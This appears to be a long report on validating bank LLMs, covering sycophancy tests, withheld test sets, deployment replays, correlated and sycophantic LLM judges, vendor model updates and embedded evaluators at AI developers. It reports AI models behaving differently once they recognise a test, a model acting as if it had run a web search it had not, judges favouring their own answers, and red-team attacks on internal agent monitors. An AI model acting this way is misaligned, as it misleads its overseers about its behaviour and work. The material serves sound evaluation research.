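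The same comparison can test a safeguard. If a new instruction cuts wrong "high risk" ratings from 10% to 2%, it removes 80% of them. If each wrong rating costs the bank €500 in lost business, the expected loss per borrower falls from €50 to €10.

The rarer the worrying answers are, the more runs a test needs. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino went from 50 to 300 runs in one version of their album test, the number of different albums rose from 7 to 11. A test should also deliver information exactly as the live system does. Their model sometimes recommended an album that the user had said in an earlier message they disliked, but never did so in 300 runs when the dislike was in the same message or an attached file.

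An average score can hide a serious error. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) gives the example of twenty narratives where nineteen read well and one omits a required counterparty. It recommends that validators report the spread of results, the worst cases, what happens when a result misses its threshold, and the versions of the model and test set.

More runs do not remove the effect of an opinion in the prompt.

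### Blind grading and withheld questions

People who grade an LLM's answers have biases of their own. In blind grading, the bank hides which version wrote an answer, what view the prompt contained and what other graders thought. An expert rating a borrower records their own rating before reading the LLM's. This keeps the expert's judgement independent, as the formula for agreement requires.

Blind graders can still disagree. When Gupta and colleagues checked an LLM judge, four people labelled 48 answers without seeing its verdicts. Their average agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. A bank therefore needs at least two graders for difficult answers and a rule for settling disputes. Graders should also count specific faults, since cautious wording can raise an overall mark.

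Withheld questions make it harder for a developer to tune a model to a test. NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes two ways a model can cheat: finding the solution to a task and exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Withholding questions helps prevent the first if the model also can't access the answers, but it doesn't fix a weak scoring rule. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 the institute began scoring models on data that developers cannot see. The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so banks still need their own questions.

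A bank might write 800 questions, share 400 with the developer and withhold the other 400 for the launch decision. NIST notes that evaluators can share a representative part of a test while preserving the rest. Suppose a new version improves from 80% to 95% on the shared questions but only from 80% to 82% on the withheld ones. The developer has probably tuned the model to the shared questions, and the improvement on the withheld ones could be due to chance.

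Withheld questions become less reliable with use. Each time the bank sends them to a vendor's service, the vendor could in principle keep them, and a detailed report of failures reveals their content. The bank has to write replacements of similar difficulty, or it won't know whether a changed score reflects the model or the questions. A model may still recognise a new question as a test.

### Tests built from real work

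The most direct way to make a test look like real work is to build it from records of that work. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with what happened after release. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

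The replays looked much less like tests than conventional evaluations did. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it classed about 5% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests. On this and two other measures of test recognition, the rates for the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the replays got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and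 the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system.

A bank could replay last quarter's requests from loan officers in the same way. It could also turn each request into a paired test by changing only the officer's opinion and keeping the untidy documents. These pairs would measure sycophancy on realistic cases, which neither design does alone.

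The bank would need permission to use the files, and would have to remove customers' details without making the text look artificial. An LLM that sends payments is harder to replay, because the replay must not touch real accounts. In OpenAI's coding tests, another LLM imitated the responses of the software tools. With access to the original conversation, the code and past responses, it produced replays that a judge model mistook for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

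A bank launching its first LLM has no past conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues also tried replaying a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on those chats were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. Public chats contain few loan files, so they would probably help a bank less.

The alternative is to make invented tests more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of a simulated scenario and choose the most lifelike version. They then asked the model whether the test transcript or a real conversation was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test 26% of the time, up from 10%, and Opus 4.8 chose it 7% of the time, up from 2%, so the models could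 still usually tell the difference. The method used about as much compute as extending each test from 30 turns to 235, and the scenarios tended to drift from the behaviour they were meant to examine.

Some signs of a test are harmless. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by its surroundings. An unusual refund request may also look suspicious in real use, but a fake account number appears only in tests, so the bank should remove it.

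### What do 300 clean tests prove?

If an LLM makes no errors in 300 independent tests, a validator can be 95% confident that the LLM's error rate on similar cases is below about 1%. An LLM with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time.

This result applies to daily use only if the model behaves there as it did in the tests. Suppose it recognised 270 of the 300 cases as tests and took extra care with them. Only the other 30 show how it treats work that it considers real, and 30 clean results put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 10%. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the model would recognise most of those too.

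The cases must also differ from one another. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. A validator who runs three loan files 100 times each learns a lot about how the model treats those three borrowers but very little about how it treats thousands of others.

### Parallel running, outcomes and monitoring

In a parallel run, the LLM works on new cases alongside staff, who make their decisions without seeing its output. The documents are real, and the developer cannot have tuned the model to them because they have only just arrived. Supervisors already knew the idea from ordinary models, as the 2011 US guidance recommended that after adjusting a model, a bank compare the outputs of both the old and new versions with later outcomes.

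Parallel running can miss sycophancy, because staff who don't use the LLM have no reason to tell it their opinions. The bank could address this by asking each officer to write the request they would have sent. Parallel running also works less well for an LLM that takes actions, because the LLM may detect that its payments never go through.

Suppose the LLM and the officers disagree on 60 of 1,000 files. A third person should decide those 60 without knowing which answer came from the LLM, and should also read a sample of the other 940, since the LLM and the officer can make the same mistake. The bank pays for the officers' usual work, the LLM and this extra review, often for weeks.

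Outcomes analysis provides the strongest evidence where outcomes exist, because neither an LLM nor its developer can adapt to a default that has not happened. But twelve-month defaults take at least twelve months to observe, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 4% to 5%, the bank would also need about 6,700 loans made with the LLM's help and as many made without it.

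Even then, the result reflects the officer's decisions as well as the LLM's advice, and no one can observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Payments missed in the first 60 days, complaints and corrected figures are available sooner but are weaker evidence. Corrections are especially weak because staff who trust the LLM too much will make few of them.

Monitoring has to cover the time before outcomes arrive. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest rerunning a fixed set of prompts and measuring how far the answers have moved since the last check and since launch. This can reveal that a vendor has changed the model without telling anyone. Informa Connect lists other reasons to validate again, including:

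- a change to the prompt or to the documents the LLM consults;
- a wider spread of results, even if the average is steady;
- a drafting tool that starts to inform decisions; and
- a change to the LLM judge that scores the answers.

A developer can eventually tune a model to fixed prompts, so the bank should also check a random sample of finished work. The LLM has no sign of this check because it happens afterwards, but the check is slow to detect a change. Suppose 2% of summaries normally omit something important, and the bank reads 50 a week and raises an alarm if it finds nine or more faulty summaries in four weeks. A false alarm would occur in about 2% of four-week periods. If the omission rate tripled to 6%, the bank would have an 85% chance of noticing within four weeks. At 1,000 summaries each working day, the LLM would have produced about 800 more faulty summaries than usual by then.

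### What if there is no single right answer?

There are many good ways to write a credit memo, but a memo can still contain an invented figure or omit a missed payment. A validator can list the facts that every memo on a file must contain and count the omissions. The validator also needs to check the facts themselves, because a memo can accurately repeat an error from its source.

A paired test can show whether an LLM adapts its loan memos to the reader, without anyone having to decide which memo is best. Suppose 200 files each contain a missed payment. The LLM writes two memos per file, one for an officer who sounds keen on the loan and one for an officer who sounds doubtful. If it omits the missed payment from 22 memos for the keen officer and 6 for the doubtful one, it is adapting to the reader in a way that matters.

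Agreement with human reviewers is a less reliable substitute for a right answer. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* describes validating an LLM that reduces alerts when a bank screens customers and payments against sanctions lists. The paper proposes measuring how much the answers vary with the prompt, how stable they are and how well they match people's judgements. These measures are sensible, but an LLM that can read an analyst's notes could match the analyst's judgement by copying the notes. The bank should hide the notes from the LLM during the test and have the analyst decide first.

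For questions of taste or tone, experts can judge blind which of two answers is better. If they often disagree, the bank should report the disagreement instead of a single score, and should be slower to let the LLM act alone on such questions.

### Can inspecting the network help?

Researchers can also look for sycophancy in a network's internal calculations. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses pairs of conversations in which the user makes a true or false claim and the model's reply is fixed, such as "Yes, that's right." Because the reply never varies, a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreeable wording.

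*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compares what happens inside a model when users state an opinion and when they claim different levels of expertise. Opinions produced distinct internal patterns, while claims to be a beginner or an expert produced overlapping ones. Opinions also changed the model's answers, but claimed expertise had little effect on them. Such results can help a validator decide which remarks to vary in a paired test.

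Internal signals are harder to interpret when the user may be right. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a measure based on the probabilities a model assigns to the right answer and to the user's wrong one. This measure cannot directly distinguish giving in to the user from changing an answer for good reason. Probes trained on known facts have a related weakness, because a bank most needs help with judgements where nobody knows the answer yet.

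Inspection also requires access to the network, which banks have only for models they can download. A bank with access could use a probe to pick out suspicious answers from thousands of loan files, then run paired tests on those files to find out whether the officer's opinion changed the result.

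## Can one AI system independently challenge another?

One AI system can help people find faults in another, but it cannot supply independent challenge by itself. Leading models tend to make the same mistakes, and an AI reviewer often adopts the opinion of the person it works with. It also has no authority to require changes to a model.

Banks still have good reasons to want an AI reviewer. If an LLM writes 1,000 loan summaries a day, people might manage to read 50 a week, while an AI reviewer could read all of them at modest cost. It doesn't get tired, and it has no bonus or promotion that depends on a launch. Medical researchers face the same problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls human review of thousands of test cases across several models "untenable" because of the cost and time.

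An AI reviewer can work as an LLM judge or as a validation agent. A judge grades another model's outputs, for example by checking whether a loan summary omits a missed payment. A validation agent does more of the validator's job by reading the developer's documents, running software tools and drafting findings about an LLM or an ordinary scorecard. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns judges.

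### What would a validation agent add?

Suppose a bank gives its validators an agent and they start finding more faults. The agent may not deserve the credit, because the bank probably also organised its records and automated its tests, and neither step needs an LLM. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, which M. Ahmadi Achachlouei published in November 2026, proposes a way to tell these effects apart. It compares three conditions:

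- P0 is current validation practice.
- P1 is a workflow with organised records and a fixed set of automated tests, but no LLM.
- P2 is P1 plus one task for an agent, such as reviewing the developer's submission.

The difference between P0 and P1 measures the benefit of automation, and the difference between P1 and P2 measures the benefit of the agent. The agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if P1 had not already reported it. It may never waive a test, set the severity of a finding or approve a model.

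No LLM agent has yet gone through this comparison. Achachlouei tested the scoring method on five scripted policies, which are fixed rules that imitate good and bad reviewers. The policies reviewed six versions of an invented credit scorecard, which contained five faults in total. P1 had already reported three of the faults, including a wrong weight that turned a declined applicant into an accepted one. It had missed the other two. In one, the developer called the forecasts acceptable although a group of borrowers had 45 defaults when 20 were expected. In the other, the developer's study of applicants' districts included no evidence on how that variable affected different groups.

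| Scripted policy | All faults found | Found beyond P1 | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the prepared right answers | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats P1's report | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates everything | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms out of a possible 14 |
| Adopts the developer's claims | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorsed all 3 false claims |

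A simple count credits each of the four flawed policies with finding 60% of the faults, though none of them found anything new. Achachlouei then gave P1 an automated check of forecasts for each group of borrowers. The policy that repeats P1's report was then credited with finding four faults out of five, although it had not changed.

We therefore still don't know what a real agent would add to deterministic checks, because the only perfect score came from an answer key. Achachlouei also wrote the policies and the scoring rules, and all six versions come from one scorecard. Earlier versions of the test software passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects. A planned pilot will give a real agent 24 cases from 12 separately written families, which is too few to establish that the agent is safe. Even if it made no serious error in 12 independent cases, its true rate of serious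 errors could be as high as 22%.

An agent also has to save enough time to pay for itself. If *C* is the fixed cost, *N* the number of validations, *c* the extra cost of each one and *r* the hourly cost of staff, the agent must save more than

(*C*/*N* + *c*) / *r*

hours per validation. With a fixed cost of $100,000, an extra $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, this is 67 hours for a bank that does 10 validations and 14 hours for one that does 50. Time that people spend checking the agent's claims counts against the saving.

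A bank can apply the same logic to an LLM judge. Ordinary software can compare every figure in a loan summary with the loan file, so the judge should get credit only for catching what the software misses, such as a summary that is accurate but misleading.

### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they fail on exactly the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer has added nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss depends on the correlation ρ between their errors. If each misses a share *p*, it is

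*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation between errors | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.56 | 6% |
| 1 | 10% |

The middle row uses a correlation measured in real AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Picking the better answer is a different task from spotting an omitted payment, so 6% is only a rough guide for a bank.

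Using a second reviewer from another company may not help much. In the same study, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between three Gemini models from Google. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already found correlated errors in older models. When two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models.

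A larger panel runs into the same limit. For *n* judges with an average error correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between the judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such failure would be expected from independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a panel was less accurate than the best single model on legal questions, with a vote of 15 models right 84% of the time and the best single model right 91% of the time.

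The difficulty of the questions explains little of why the models fail on the same ones. Kohli estimated that difficulty accounted for 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models hardly changed. Similar training is a plausible cause, but neither study establishes it.

A weaker reviewer can be more useful than a second strong one if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download. Suppose a bank pairs a judge that is wrong in 10% of cases with a small one that is wrong in 34%, about the rate in their test. Both would be wrong in 4.4% of cases, compared with 6% for two strong judges. But they would disagree on about 35% of cases, compared with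 8% for two strong judges, and the bank would need more staff time because a person has to settle each disagreement.

### Do judges favour answers like their own?

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in Goel and colleagues' study gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

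Judges seem to favour their own answers too. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. Every judge placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Giving the judges detailed criteria did not remove the effect, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same for other tasks.

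Researchers dispute whether this is favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that cannot answer a question may also fail to recognise a good answer, and so may pick its own wrong one by chance. To test this, they measured how often judges picked another model's equally wrong answer when it replaced their own. Chance errors of this kind accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, though the models were mostly old.

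Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having models choose story elements from a fixed list. After they adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, judges that could not see the source no longer favoured their own choices. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

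These researchers disagree more about the cause than about the danger. A model that has learned an outdated treatment will recommend it and rate the recommendation highly, without any favouritism. Ansari and colleagues' measure would count this as self-preference, and a bank would have the same problem with an outdated lending rule. Hiding the author's name is very easy and prevents the labelling effect, but it doesn't prevent shared mistakes, so a bank should at least avoid having the same model write and grade its summaries.

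### Whose opinion does the judge give?

An AI reviewer, like the model it reviews, can be sycophantic towards the validator who instructs it. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested this with recent models in twelve configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each played an auditor making an estimate, such as how much a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills. Someone then called the estimate too high or too low without giving a reason.

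| Who objected | Configurations whose average estimate moved significantly |
|---|---|
| The partner in charge of the audit | 9 of 12 |
| A colleague of equal rank | 7 of 12 |
| A reviewer from another firm | 7 of 12 |

The client's finance chief had much less success. When he called the estimate too high, none of the GPT-6, Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet models lowered it in any trial. Hints about a promotion or a job with the client made models change their estimates less, and they often reported the job offer as a threat to their independence.

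This is encouraging if the bank worries about a developer who wants a quick launch. But a validator resembles the colleagues and outside reviewers the models deferred to. When models changed their estimates, they usually justified the new figure from the case documents and did not mention the objection. A committee reading the record would therefore mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

The experiment involved one fictional client, one objection at a time and no right answer, so it cannot show whether the changes made the estimates worse. The GPT-6 models and Opus also changed their estimates almost only towards the more cautious figure. A sceptical validator is therefore more likely than a lenient one to have its own view repeated back by those models.

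*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had right answers for most of its tasks. Nine judges changed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts under repeated scripted objections, and most of the changes were away from the right answer. The study deliberately used borderline cases, and its models are now several versions old. Most judges grade an answer once and receive no objections, so a bank can avoid much of this problem by not sending objections to its judge.

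An opinion in the judge's instructions can still sway its verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could use software tools to check the evidence itself. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived in the new system, but it gave the work a failing grade because of a false warning from an "expert" who had supposedly screened it. Validators should therefore keep their own views, and any earlier review, out of the judge's prompt.

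The reviewed model's wording can sway the judge as well. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences, such as a claim that an expert had validated the solution, to wrong solutions of maths problems. This raised the scores from 14 older judges by up to 8% on average. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that making one of two answers sound more confident shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt, but by at most 2 points with the most resistant prompting method. A bank can test its own judge by giving it two versions of a faulty summary that differ only in how confident they sound.

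### Incentives, competence and influence

The people who set up an AI reviewer have salaries to protect, even though the reviewer does not. A developer could try five reviewers and report the results of the most lenient, or reword the instructions until enough summaries pass. This would recreate the old system in Gujarat, where polluting plants chose their own auditors. The validators should choose the reviewer, and they should fix its instructions and the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

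A judge's competence depends on the task. The three leading judges in Hossain and colleagues' study averaged 92% accuracy on general questions but 71% on safety questions. A bank therefore needs to measure its judge's accuracy on cases where experts have already established the faults. It must also give the judge the whole loan file, not only the summary.

An AI reviewer lacks influence more than anything else, because nobody has to respond to the faults it reports. The bank can give it some influence by requiring a person to answer each serious finding in writing before any LLM goes live. This lets the AI reviewer delay a launch but not approve one, which is sensible because a mistaken delay usually does less harm than a mistaken approval.

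### Can humans keep the final decision?

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they show people where to look. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 daily summaries contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer flags 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 sound summaries (5%). People who read those 67 summaries carefully would find 18 faults, compared with one or two if they read 67 chosen at random.

The objection is that people may then approve whatever the tool passes, since they tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. In this example, two faulty summaries a day would go through unread. That is a large improvement for a bank that used to read only a small sample. But if careful staff had been reading every summary and catching 19 of the 20 faults, replacing them with the tool would double the number of faults missed, from one a day to two.

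Reading a sample of what the tool passed is a weak safeguard. A random 50 of the 933 passed summaries would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two faulty ones. The bank would learn more from planted faults, which can test both the tool and its human reviewers. If the tool missed 10 of 100 planted faults, its true miss rate would probably be between 6% and 17%. The planted faults should copy mistakes that the LLM has made, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

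The person who approves the LLM should also grade some summaries blind, against the complete loan files. This takes hours that the tool was supposed to save. If the bank cannot spare them, the tool is effectively deciding whether to approve the LLM, and the bank should validate the tool as strictly as the LLM it reviews.

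## Who can challenge a model that a bank rents from an outside developer?

A bank can challenge how it uses a rented LLM, but it usually cannot examine the LLM itself or make the developer change it. Evaluators who work inside the developer can see much more. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit such evaluators, and in November one of the evaluators publicly contradicted Anthropic. But they cannot force a change either, and they study severe risks to society rather than errors in loan files.

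### What a bank can see of a vendor's LLM

Most banks use an LLM by sending prompts over the internet to the vendor's computers. They can log every answer and read the developer's system card. Their contracts may also state how long the vendor keeps prompts and how much notice it gives before retiring a version.

The bank usually cannot see the training data, the weights (the connection strengths that training produced) or the test results that the developer chose not to publish. Without the training data, a validator cannot check whether the model was trained on a public test. Without the weights, they cannot use probes, and without the unpublished results, they cannot tell whether the published ones are typical.

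The validator also loses influence. They can have the bank reword its instructions to the LLM, restrict what staff use it for, or recommend against using it at all. But a vendor with thousands of customers is unlikely to retrain a model because one bank's validator found a fault. The bank's main threat is to leave, but that becomes less credible with each system it builds on the same LLM.

A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has the weights and decides when the version changes, but it doesn't see the training data.

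### Vendor models in SR 26-2

In a short section of SR 26-2 on vendor products, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methodology, but maintain that the principles of model risk management still apply. They consider validation of vendor products important and allow "internal or outside parties" to do it.

Because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, the section covers a credit score that a bank buys from a vendor, but not an LLM from the same vendor. A bank can still apply the section by analogy, since in both cases it answers for decisions based on a model it cannot open. The analogy works better for some practices than for others:

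| What SR 26-2 suggests for a vendor model | What a bank can do with a vendor LLM |
|---|---|
| Understand its design and conceptual soundness | Read the system card and test behaviour; nobody can fully explain the network |
| Understand the data behind it | Very little beyond the vendor's general description |
| Monitor it and compare outputs with outcomes | Nearly everything, using the bank's own files |
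| Document and justify any customisation | Everything, since the bank writes its own instructions and chooses the documents |

The bank can therefore validate its application much more thoroughly than the underlying model. Validating the application is useful because the application is what affects customers, but a change to the model can invalidate the results.

### When the vendor changes the model

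Suppose a validator spends March testing an LLM that summarises loan files, and the vendor replaces the model in April without telling anyone. The March results no longer apply, because the new model may be worse at the bank's task even if it is better on average.

With version pinning, the bank asks for a specific dated version of the model and keeps using it until it chooses to move, so it can test the replacement before any customer is affected. The vendor may still change the software around the model, such as a filter that blocks some requests. Vendors also eventually retire old versions, so pinning only postpones the testing. Six months' notice would be plenty for a bank with one application, but a bank with 40 applications on that version, and two validators who each need two weeks per application, would need 40 weeks.

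That bank has to start with the applications that could do the most harm. SR 26-2 offers a sensible approach to the rest. When a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggest telling users about the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

When validators do retest, they should compare the versions file by file. Suppose the old version made errors on 16 of 400 files and the new one makes errors on 18, with only 6 files in common. The error rates are similar, but the update has fixed 10 errors and introduced 12. Staff who had learned to check for misread overtime pay, the old version's usual mistake, may not notice that the new version omits missed payments. Because an LLM's answers vary between runs, the validator should also run the old version twice. If 4 files switch between correct and incorrect across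 those two runs and 22 switch between versions, the update probably explains most of the difference.

To detect unannounced updates, the bank has to rerun a fixed set of prompts regularly. If it reruns them once a month, an update will go unnoticed for about ten working days on average, or 10,000 summaries at a bank that produces 1,000 a day. Running 50 prompts every morning would cost little and shorten the delay, but would reveal only large changes.

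The OCC's November framework for examiners takes a similar approach but imposes no requirements. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may reassess each use of AI when a material change occurs. A bank can do this only if it knows about the change, so advance notice is probably the most valuable term it can negotiate.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late. Some of the worst failures may occur inside the developer long before release, many risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model, and models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because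 it wants to do embedded evaluation itself. But a bank has the same problem, because it sees only the finished model.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the resident examiners that supervisors place in the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

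On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic.

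| Evaluator | What it examines | What it sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Its own reports, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control over them | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
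| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Model internals | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

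The restriction on interviews could matter more than the redactions. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from interviewing employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had skipped a safety test and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe Apollo's working conditions as essential to the agreement.

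### Who pays, and who can force a change?

METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's *Updates* records funding commitments of about $71 million in six months, so no single developer could cut off its funding. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

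Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a consultancy that will also evaluate its models. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, and acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation. An evaluator that builds a business on a developer's investment has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with that developer, much like the auditors whom polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid.

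Refusing payment removes only part of this incentive, because in all these arrangements the developer chooses the evaluator and decides whether to continue the arrangement. An unpaid evaluator that offends the developer could still lose the access its work depends on.

None of the agreements lets an evaluator stop a release or order a correction. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubts that those staff would meet the independence standards for accountants.

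METR therefore resembles a bank examiner more in its access than in its power. Resident examiners work for a public authority that the bank cannot dismiss. When the ECB reviewed banks' models, most of its decisions restricted or modified how a bank could use its model. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings and hope that the public, customers or legislators respond. Transluce has one more route, because its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This resembles a validator's right to take a concern to a manager's superiors, although the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

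### Can an evaluator contradict the developer?

METR's reports of 5 November 2026 are the best test of independent challenge so far. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

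The public statement may have been literally true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. Only someone with the private report could have corrected that impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

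METR's staff therefore contradicted the developer publicly on an important point, whatever their social ties. This is weaker evidence that they would find a problem the developer had missed, since Anthropic's private report already contained the doubts. METR's practical exercises are better evidence of that. METR lists two from 2026, one at each company, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. They found new vulnerabilities both times.

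METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models were included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

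Readers cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might therefore have reached a different conclusion from it, and readers have no way to know.

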